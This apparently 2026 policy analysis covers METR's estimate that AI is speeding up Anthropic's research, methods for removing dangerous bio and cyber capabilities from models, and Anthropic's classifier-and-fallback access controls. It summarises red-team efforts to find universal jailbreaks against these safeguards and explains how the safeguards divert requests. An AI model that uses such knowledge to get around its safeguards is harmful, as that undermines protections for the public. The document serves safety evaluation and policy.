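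The main published evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the results:

| Calculation | Multiple of the earlier pace |
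|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, or its earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities. If the earlier scores were too low, the recent rise looks steeper than it was, and the 1.9 is too high.

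A faster pace could have causes other than AI. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as a cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but thinks other factors had a larger role in late 2025, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. One possible factor is the arrival of models that reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April and attributed it to these models. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

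Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible reason, and the redaction may even be a safety measure, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. That judgement is easier to trust because METR takes no payment from Anthropic.

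### Code, surveys and researchers' time

Other evidence from inside the company is weaker. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but cautions that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents must still have at least doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

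Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument starts from the fact that progress comes from both compute and better methods. Suppose that methods used to supply 60% of progress and compute 40%. If compute keeps growing as before and total progress doubles, the pace of finding better methods has to rise by a factor m, where

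2 = 0.4 + 0.6m, so m ≈ 2.7

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so if only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by a factor of m², or about 7. Cotra estimates a range of 4 to 9, then raises it to about 10 because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, but the apparent match with the figure of 10 shouldn't count for much. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

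The acceleration may also be limited to work that a computer can grade. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that the length of task a model can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models managed tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to study is a large part of research, and models still seem to be poor at it.

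It is also uncertain whether the acceleration will cause further acceleration. METR found no bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the findings as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that runaway progress will follow. A doubling without more compute contradicts the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent any large gain, though the shortage could still slow progress later.

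### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

According to Cotra, Anthropic's threshold for this risk requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI rather than from compute or other inputs.

In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a confidential version that was less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two and more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in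 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

The September card for Mythos 5.1 again rated the risk as low and described the model's contribution to research as in line with current trends. In early November, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. Four days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model did not trigger the threshold.

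Mowshowitz objected to that decision under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here", because METR had just estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's own estimates had been rising for weeks, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). The card for Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5, and a later card gave about 1.7. Cotra also believes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

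In Anthropic's defence, the estimate of 1.9 is below the threshold of 2. METR also compared recent progress with an average over 19 months, while the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If progress was unusually fast for part of those months, the ratio to that faster rate could be lower than 1.9.

But Mowshowitz has the better argument. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.9 from 2, and the wording covers progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed. A company that tells investors it may be about to meet a threshold should prepare as if it already has. Treating the threshold as crossed would not mean concluding that Mythos 5.2 was about to cause a catastrophe, and METR's own review of the July models shows that the two judgements can differ.

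### Should these findings delay a release?

Holding Mythos 5.2 back from the public would have done little to slow the acceleration of AI research. Anthropic's staff can use a model for research before customers get it, and part of METR's evidence came from models the company had not released. A delay would let the company keep the speed-up while denying the model to everyone else, including people who work on defences. The more important decision is whether the company may use a model to build its successor, so the model should be evaluated before staff get access. If the result is worrying, the developer can restrict that use or slow the next training run. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow its improvement of models.

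Governments also need the evidence behind such a decision. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted report. A confidential briefing would be quicker and would keep the technical details from competitors.

Job losses are a weaker reason to delay a release. Forecasts of them are poor, a rival may release a similar model within months, and elected governments have better tools than a developer does, such as unemployment benefits and retraining.

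The speed of job losses could justify an exception. Suppose 100,000 people work in an occupation and 8,000 leave it each year for other reasons. If a model eliminates 8,000 jobs a year, employers can stop hiring instead of dismissing anyone, though this makes it hard for new workers to enter the occupation. If it eliminates 40,000 in the first year, 32,000 people lose their jobs. Spreading the same loss over five years would avoid those dismissals. A gradual release could therefore help if the developer had strong evidence that the loss would otherwise be sudden, and if competitors would not immediately offer similar models.

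Current measures can rarely supply that evidence. In most cases the developer should release the model and publish its success rate on each kind of work, the cost of an attempt and of checking it, and later the number of people in each occupation who use the model. Governments and unions should get the success rates and costs before launch, since a union negotiating a three-year contract in March needs to know what a model due in April can do.

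## Reducing a dangerous capability in the model before release

When a developer warns a government that its model may replace workers, the government has time to prepare. A warning helps much less when the model can write exploits or explain how to grow a virus, because a single user could do great harm before the government is ready. A developer that finds such an ability can restrict who has access to it or reduce the ability in the model itself.

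Removing a dangerous capability from a model is expensive. The most thorough methods act during pretraining, so the developer has to decide what to remove months before it can test the finished model, and correcting a mistake may mean training the model again. Removal also takes the capability away from honest users. A company that hosts its own model can instead block dangerous requests with classifiers, which cost much less and can be adjusted within days.

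After an open-weight model is released, people can run it without the developer's classifiers and train away its refusals, and the developer can't recall it. The only lasting protection is the model's lack of dangerous capability, so reducing that capability can be worth a noticeable loss of usefulness. For a hosted model, reducing it is more of a backup in case someone jailbreaks the model or steals its weights.

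How much useful capability the model loses also depends on how closely it is tied to the dangerous capability. Few people need to know how to make a pathogen more contagious, but most of the knowledge used to attack an operating system is also needed to maintain one.

| Method | When it acts | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before pretraining | Removes text about the dangerous topic |
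| Confinement | During pretraining | Steers the topic into a set of weights, then deletes them |
| Leaving material out | In later training | Drops exercises and data that teach the skill |
| Unlearning | After training | Alters the finished model to suppress what it knows |

### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Their full filter had two stages:

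1. A program searched every document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". A language model had compiled the list from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. Some 92% of the pretraining documents passed this stage and needed no further check.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and discarded those that seemed to be about the dangerous topic, while letting ordinary biology through.

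The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version of the filter did not use the classifier and removed every pretraining document the blocklist flagged, more than 8% of the total.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The unfiltered model got about half the questions right. The filtered models scored close to the 25% that guessing would give, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

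The researchers then trained the models further on text about the removed topic, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, covering 300 million tokens, which was over ten times more than the best methods applied after training could withstand. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the amount of text in the models' original training data. Filtering makes a removed skill harder to restore, but enough further training can still restore it.

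O'Brien and colleagues found that their models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, as it would be if the model had a search tool.

Anthropic published a weaker result in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%,

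share of knowledge kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 67%

The filter therefore cut the model's above-chance accuracy by a third, which amounts to only 29 fewer correct answers per thousand questions. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. The two studies' results probably differ so much because O'Brien and colleagues over-filtered on purpose, whereas Chen and colleagues chose a threshold that did not lower scores on any of their tests of harmless abilities.

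Anthropic's study also shows why evaluating a filter should include training a model on the filtered data. The researchers compared several classifiers on synthetic documents written by a language model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions performed best. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the real documents were too different from the synthetic ones.

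Both studies kept or discarded whole documents. A document filter can remove two paragraphs on a dangerous technique from a long history of medicine only by discarding the whole history. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology. In one version, they left the medical tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them. In the other, they replaced the tokens with a blank marker.

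With blank markers, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent was an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th. Models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The token-filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, even though having read so little about medicine might have made those questions harder to recognise.

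Anthropic nevertheless decided against using training data filtering as its main defence against chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse at the company, explained on X that removing only text directly about such weapons had little effect on what models could do. Removing enough to matter would probably take out so much biology and chemistry that the models would be far less useful to scientists. Wei also expects filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools.

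Wei gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how good Anthropic's filter was. The reasoning is convincing for a hosted model with good classifiers, but less so for an open-weight model, because an attacker can remove the alternatives to filtering.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Every filter misses some text, and a large model can learn a lot from the small amount that gets through. Rathi and Radford mention, as an early example, that GPT-2 picked up basic French from short French phrases scattered through English documents.

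Gradient routing is meant to cope with dangerous text that nobody labelled. The developer sets aside some of the model's weights before training, and only those weights change when the model trains on text labelled as dangerous. If the method works, what the model learns from unlabelled dangerous text also ends up mostly in those weights, because that is where the model already handles the subject. The developer deletes them when training ends.

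Shilov and colleagues tested an improved version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They trained a small model on English Wikipedia, confined its knowledge of biology to part of the model, and then removed that knowledge. When some of the labels were wrong, this method balanced forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge better than data filtering did. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many further training steps as it did after a standard unlearning method.

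A developer could also keep a copy of the weights it deletes and give the complete model to vetted biologists, so it wouldn't have to train a separate model for them. But removing knowledge of biology from a small model is much easier than removing knowledge of one dangerous area of biology from a frontier model.

### Leaving material out of later training

Later training also adds skills, so a developer can limit a dangerous capability by leaving relevant material out of that training. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". Opus 5 finds software flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but, as the Firefox test showed, is much worse at exploiting them. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the model's weakness at dangerous tasks partly to the training that Anthropic avoided. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also differ in other ways, so comparing their scores can't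 isolate the effect of leaving out that training.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, with far more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. As this training increased, the model also got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws.

According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the skill to two sources: security material mixed into the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

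It then measured the effect on an in-house test. The model gets the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the program itself and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The programs include the Linux kernel, with its usual protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

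| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 90.5 − 33.3 = 57.2 points over K3. The released model gained 81.0 − 33.3 = 47.7 points. So

share of the gain kept = 47.7 / 57.2 = 83%

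Trimming removed about a sixth of the new skill. It did not reduce the skill K3 had already learned, because K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights.

An attacker might make up even that sixth by trying more often. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, an 81% success rate over three attempts would mean about 43% per attempt, compared with 54% for the untrimmed model. At least one of five attempts would then succeed 94% of the time, which is more often than with three attempts on the untrimmed model. Extra attempts would help less than this in practice because real tasks vary in difficulty, but they take an attacker very little effort.

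Moonshot aimed only to keep its open weights from advancing the limit of what AI can do in hacking, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The cuts also kept K3.1 Pro from overtaking DeepSeek's open model on Moonshot's own test. However, the comparison with closed models makes the release look safer than it is, because most people can use those models only with classifiers that restrict them, whereas K3.1 Pro comes with its full remaining ability.

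The trimming seems to have removed little of K3.1 Pro's general coding ability. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. However, Maier describes comparing the trimmed and untrimmed versions only on exploits, so the size of any loss in general coding ability is unknown. It would be very small if the untrimmed version had scored 66% on Terminal-Bench, but much larger if it had scored 75%.

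### Independent tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. A month later UK AISI compared the model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, and found their performance similar on three new practice networks. According to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), no open-weight model had reached this level before. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the number of complete attacks:

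| Practice network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| Small company, attacker already inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Harder version, attacker outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Well-secured network with no planted weakness | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Kimi never refused, and each successful run cost about $42. No defenders were monitoring the networks, and ten attempts are too few to detect a moderate difference between the models.

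These tests show that a model can still attack a small company's network by itself after its developer has reduced its cyberattack capability. They can't show how much the reduction achieved without results from the same tests on the original model. They also leave out exploit development, the skill Moonshot used to measure the reduction. The model might be clearly worse at exploit development and still do well on a network where an attacker mostly needs stolen passwords and patience.

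### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is the only one of these methods that a developer can start after tests have found a problem, and it takes little compute because the model is already trained. Circuit breaking, one of the best-performing techniques, adds small sets of new weights and trains them to leave the model's internal activity unchanged on harmless text, but to alter it so much on dangerous text that the model can no longer use the information it learned.

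Dangerous knowledge tends to remain in a model after training meant to suppress it. O'Brien and colleagues report that at most a few hundred steps of further training consistently undo existing techniques for making models resist tampering. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering was ten times as robust to such training as a leading unlearning method.

Reducing a dangerous capability can also weaken useful ones. O'Brien and colleagues left one technique out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and earlier tests had found that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

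Unlearning is still useful alongside filtering. A filtered model can use dangerous text that someone puts in its prompt, and circuit breaking makes that harder. O'Brien and colleagues found the combination stronger than either method alone, but none of the defences they tried stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing information.

### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, a week after announcing that it would limit access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said that the new model's cyber abilities were less advanced than those of Mythos Preview, and that during training the company had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to reduce them while leaving other abilities alone.

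Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports the cyber results from the system card. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox 147, full exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |
| Firefox 147, partial success | 22.8% | 45.2% | – |

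Opus 4.6 is a more useful comparison than Mythos Preview for judging whether Opus 4.7's hacking ability was reduced before release. Mythos Preview is more capable in general, so the gap between it and Opus 4.7 is not evidence of a reduction. *Two Red Bars* (2026) points out that Opus 4.7 scored 10.9 points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of ordinary software engineering, but 0.7 points lower on CyberGym. Better programmers are usually better hackers, so one would expect the CyberGym score to rise as well, and something may have held it down.

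But the rate of partial success on Firefox nearly doubled, which is hard to explain if the trimming worked. Scores on Cybench were too close to the maximum to show much either way. Opus 4.7 also lost 4.4 points on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, and the trimming may or may not have caused that.

Comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the experiment would answer most of these questions, but Anthropic's announcement gives no scores for such a version. Anthropic also doesn't claim in the announcement that the experiment worked. The company launched the model with classifiers that block high-risk cyber requests, so it evidently did not rely only on reducing the model's capability. It is reasonable to treat Opus 4.7 as about as good at hacking as its predecessor, though outsiders can't tell why.

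### How to verify trimming

Verification requires two builds of the model that are identical except for the trimming. Testers then compare them in three ways:

| Comparison | Good result | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The dangerous skill | The trimmed build does much worse | It may be refusing, or the tests may be too easy |
| Useful skills close to it | Both builds do about equally well | The chosen skills may be too remote to suffer |
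| The dangerous skill after both builds get the same further training | The trimmed build stays well behind | An attacker may train harder than the testers did |

For the first comparison, testers should use low-refusal versions of both builds, give them good tools, and run the test with and without relevant documents in the prompt. A trimmed model that can regain the capability with a search engine is not much safer. Testers should take particular care with multiple-choice tests, because a model can sometimes pick the right option from the way the options are written. O'Brien and colleagues prepared a version of WMDP-Bio without questions that allow this.

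The second comparison should include the skills that reducing the capability is most likely to harm. For example, a developer who removes text on biological weapons from the training data will learn much more from a test of undergraduate virology than from a history quiz. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, a good choice would be the ability to find and repair security flaws, which defenders need.

The third comparison matters most for open weights. Suppose the untrimmed build solves 60% of dangerous tasks and the trimmed one 20%. After a modest amount of further training, the trimmed build solves 55%. Then

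share of the skill restored = (55 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 88%

A system card that reported only the first two figures would make the trimming look successful. For a hosted model it might be, because users can't retrain the weights. For an open-weight model, trimming has only modestly increased the effort an attacker needs, and the card should state roughly by how much.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model. It had already filtered some dangerous material from the pretraining data. Its researchers then trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, with web browsing for the biology tasks. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold in both fields. Compared with other open models, it may have slightly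 increased what people could do in biology.

This test was a sound basis for releasing the weights because it measured what a skilled attacker could get the model to do. It didn't measure how much filtering had reduced the capability, because OpenAI compared the retrained model with other models and not with an otherwise identical model trained without the filtering. The result will also become outdated, because people can apply newer training techniques to weights they have already downloaded. A developer should therefore leave a wider safety margin than it would for a model it can withdraw.

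Training a full-size twin may double the cost of a frontier model. A developer can instead train pairs of smaller models and see how the effect changes with size, as Rathi and Radford did. If it trims only the later training stages, it can make both versions from the same pretrained model, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. A government institute could compare the two versions privately, so that nobody has to publish the dangerous one. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a partial precedent. It reports a joint British and American evaluation of K3 done while the model's open-weight release was still pending.

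### Does trimming disarm defenders?

Moonshot itself argues against heavily reducing a model's dangerous capabilities. It says that open models help defenders, such as people checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and that capabilities should spread gradually. A volunteer who maintains a small library may not qualify for a company's vetted-access programme and may not be allowed to send the code to someone else's server. If the open model can't recognise a dangerous flaw, the volunteer loses more than a criminal group that can afford to retrain it.

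For hacking, this is a strong argument against removing everything to do with security, but a weaker one against removing practice in writing exploits. The results for Opus 5 suggest that a model can be fairly weak at writing exploits and still do most of what the volunteer needs, though it would be less helpful in deciding what to repair first.

Few people need the dangerous details in biology, and most of them work for institutions that a developer can check. A developer could train a model on filtered data for general use, then continue training a copy on the removed material and offer that copy only to registered researchers. The copy would have to stay on the developer's servers, so a company that only publishes weights couldn't do this.

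### Does the skill return with general ability?

Another objection to removing security material from training is that it will eventually fail, because a model that programs well enough can work out how to attack software without being taught hacking. Anthropic says that any cyber skill Opus 5 has probably reflects general gains in ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on real exploits rose from 33% to 81% even though security material had been removed from its training.

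For hacking, the objection is largely right. Trimming the later stages of training can delay the skill by a few months at most. That delay can still be useful if people spend it repairing software, but it helps little if a rival releases an untrimmed model in the same month.

A model can't, however, work out particular facts by reasoning alone, such as which mutations appeared in a certain experiment on a flu virus. If it never read the paper, it has to find it or repeat the experiment. The experiments on filtering so far also weigh against the objection, since Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. But their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, over 1,500 times as many. A model of that size may be able to infer much of what the filter removed, or look it up if it has a search tool.

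Filtering is therefore most promising for open-weight models in biology, where the dangerous facts are fairly specific and honest users can mostly do without them. A developer that publishes weights should filter such material by default, since doing so took O'Brien and colleagues less than 1% of the training compute. It should also test the model with a search tool before relying on filtering. If the model can find and use the papers that were filtered out, filtering protects only against people who run the model offline.

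## Restricting a capability without changing the model

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can restrict who has access to a dangerous capability instead of removing it from the model. The same weights can then serve both the public and vetted specialists. But because the model still has the capability, the public's safety depends on how well the restrictions work.

Since April 2026 Anthropic has relied mainly on access restriction for its strongest models, though it also experimented with trimming on Opus 4.7.

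### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer the model to the public. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations that defend or supply critical software, so they could start repairs before attackers had a comparable model. The software developer Willison (2026) agreed with the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June, and that about 150 more organisations would join.

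Holding back the whole model also denied it to people who would never ask about hacking, such as an accountant with a messy spreadsheet. On 9 June Anthropic therefore released the same weights in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with safeguards that hand certain requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards, went to the Glasswing partners. Apart from a suspension of access that month, the pairing has continued ever since:

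| 2026 | For the public | For vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| April | No version | Mythos Preview |
| June | Fable 5, with almost all biology and hacking requests diverted | Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners |
| September | Fable 5.1, which may look for flaws in source code | Mythos 5.1, for verified life scientists and, from October, security professionals |
| November | Fable 5.2, with fewer blocks | Mythos 5.2, by application |

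### How the safeguards divert a request

The September card describes the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 in three steps:

1. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on anything that seems related to hacking.
2. A classifier, itself a language model, examines what the probe passed on. The two results together determine whether to block the exchange.
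3. On most interfaces, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 then answers instead of Fable 5.1.

Anthropic calls the third step a fallback. It is milder than a refusal because the user still gets an answer from a capable model, Opus 4.8, and is told about the switch. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

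Blocked questions about AI research and biology go to the newer Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 finds software flaws about as often as Mythos 5 does, which is probably why Anthropic doesn't use it as the fallback for hacking.

The following table shows which model is meant to answer various requests to Fable 5.1:

| Request | Model that answers |
|---|---|
| Write secure code or repair a known flaw | Fable 5.1 |
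| Look for flaws in source code | Fable 5.1 |
| Look for flaws in a compiled program | Opus 4.8 |
| Write an exploit | Opus 4.8 |
| Explain the results of a blood test | Fable 5.1 |
| Help with virology, toxicology or molecular design | Opus 5 |

Anthropic treats source code differently from compiled programs because a program's owner normally has the source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled program. The distinction is useful but rough, since a security analyst may need to examine a supplier's compiled program, and anyone, including an attacker, can read open-source code.

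The classifiers may also react to material the user did not write. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, reports that the checks on Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results. If Fable's checks work the same way, a request to summarize a folder could trigger a fallback because of one old security report inside it.

One of Fable 5's safeguards, which limits help with building frontier AI models, at first took effect without any notice to the user. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said that hidden safeguards can be narrower and so wrongly block very few requests, but that hiding them had been "the wrong tradeoff". The Anthropic card for June now describes an ordinary fallback to an Opus model. Anthropic expected the visible version to block more harmless requests, since people can more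 easily work around a safeguard they can see. The change is still worthwhile, because a researcher who doesn't know that a safeguard has affected an answer may blame the model or trust a poor result.

### The claim of no cyber uplift

The September card gives no hacking scores for Fable 5.1. The classifiers fired consistently on every cyber capability test Anthropic tried, so Opus 4.8 handled the tasks instead, and the scores were nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8 alone. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 provides no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8.

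This conclusion depends on the safeguards holding. Behind them is the model that succeeded in almost every Firefox trial, so an attacker who got past them would gain far more than Opus 4.8 can offer. If m is the share of an attacker's requests that get past the safeguards, and requests succeed or fail independently, then

success rate = (1 − m) × rate with Opus 4.8 + m × rate with the unprotected model

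Suppose, with invented numbers, that Opus 4.8 succeeds at 5% of some dangerous task and the unprotected model at 65%. If 1% of requests get past the safeguards, the attacker succeeds 5.6% of the time, barely more than with Opus 4.8 alone. If half get past, the attacker succeeds 35% of the time. Occasional misses therefore matter much less than a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request and would bring m, the share of requests that get past, close to 1.

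Whether the safeguards hold is a different question from whether they fire on standard tests, because nobody taking those tests is trying to avoid them. Anthropic also commissioned attempts to break the safeguards:

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a bug bounty, on Fable 5 | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| UK AISI, on Fable 5 | A brief first look | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |
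| Trajectory Labs, on Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs, on Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker, on Fable 5.1 | 200 harmful or dual-use questions | Useful information on two dual-use questions |

Testers obtained a working exploit in four of Trajectory Labs' sessions, but Anthropic attributes the critical steps to another model they were using and expects weaker models to do about as well unaided. The card reports no test of that expectation with weaker models working alone on those tasks.

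These are good results, but they come from little testing. Seventy-four hours is less than two working weeks for one person, and a model on public sale faces far more attackers with far more time. UK AISI's result is the most worrying, because a skilled team made progress quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reports that security experts also warned in June that the guardrails might not be sufficient. Anthropic said in its June announcement that it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and that it aims to make any that remain slow and costly enough for the company to catch them before many people use them.

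Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It says it will not train models on this data and will log every time an employee views it. A law firm or hospital might still object to having its requests stored, even if none triggers a classifier.

The claim of no uplift also has a gap unrelated to jailbreaks. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, and the answers come from the stronger model. It could well be more useful than Opus 4.8 for this work, both to attackers and to maintainers. Allowing the work is reasonable because defenders need it most, but the claim of no uplift is accurate only for the work that the safeguards block.

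### What wrong blocks cost

Like the detector for users in distress, a classifier for a rare kind of misuse will mostly flag the wrong people. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is malicious, and a check catches 99% of malicious sessions but also flags 2% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented. In a million sessions:

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | 19,998 |

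share of flags that are right = 99 / (99 + 19,998) = 0.5%

The check interrupts about 200 harmless sessions for every malicious one it stops. Closing every flagged account would be indefensible at that rate. With a fallback, the interruptions are tolerable because most of the 19,998 users get a good answer instead of a very good one.

A second check also helps. Suppose a slower classifier reads only the flagged sessions, keeps the flag on 99% of the malicious ones and clears 95% of the harmless ones. That leaves 98 malicious sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 9% of the remaining flags are correct. The second check lets one more attacker through but spares 19,000 people an interruption. The slower classifier also costs less to run this way than on all traffic, because it reads only 2% of sessions.

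When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average doesn't show whether the fallbacks were concentrated in particular fields. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and all of them fell back, along with 1% of the rest, the overall rate would be only about 4%, even though the model would be useless to biologists.

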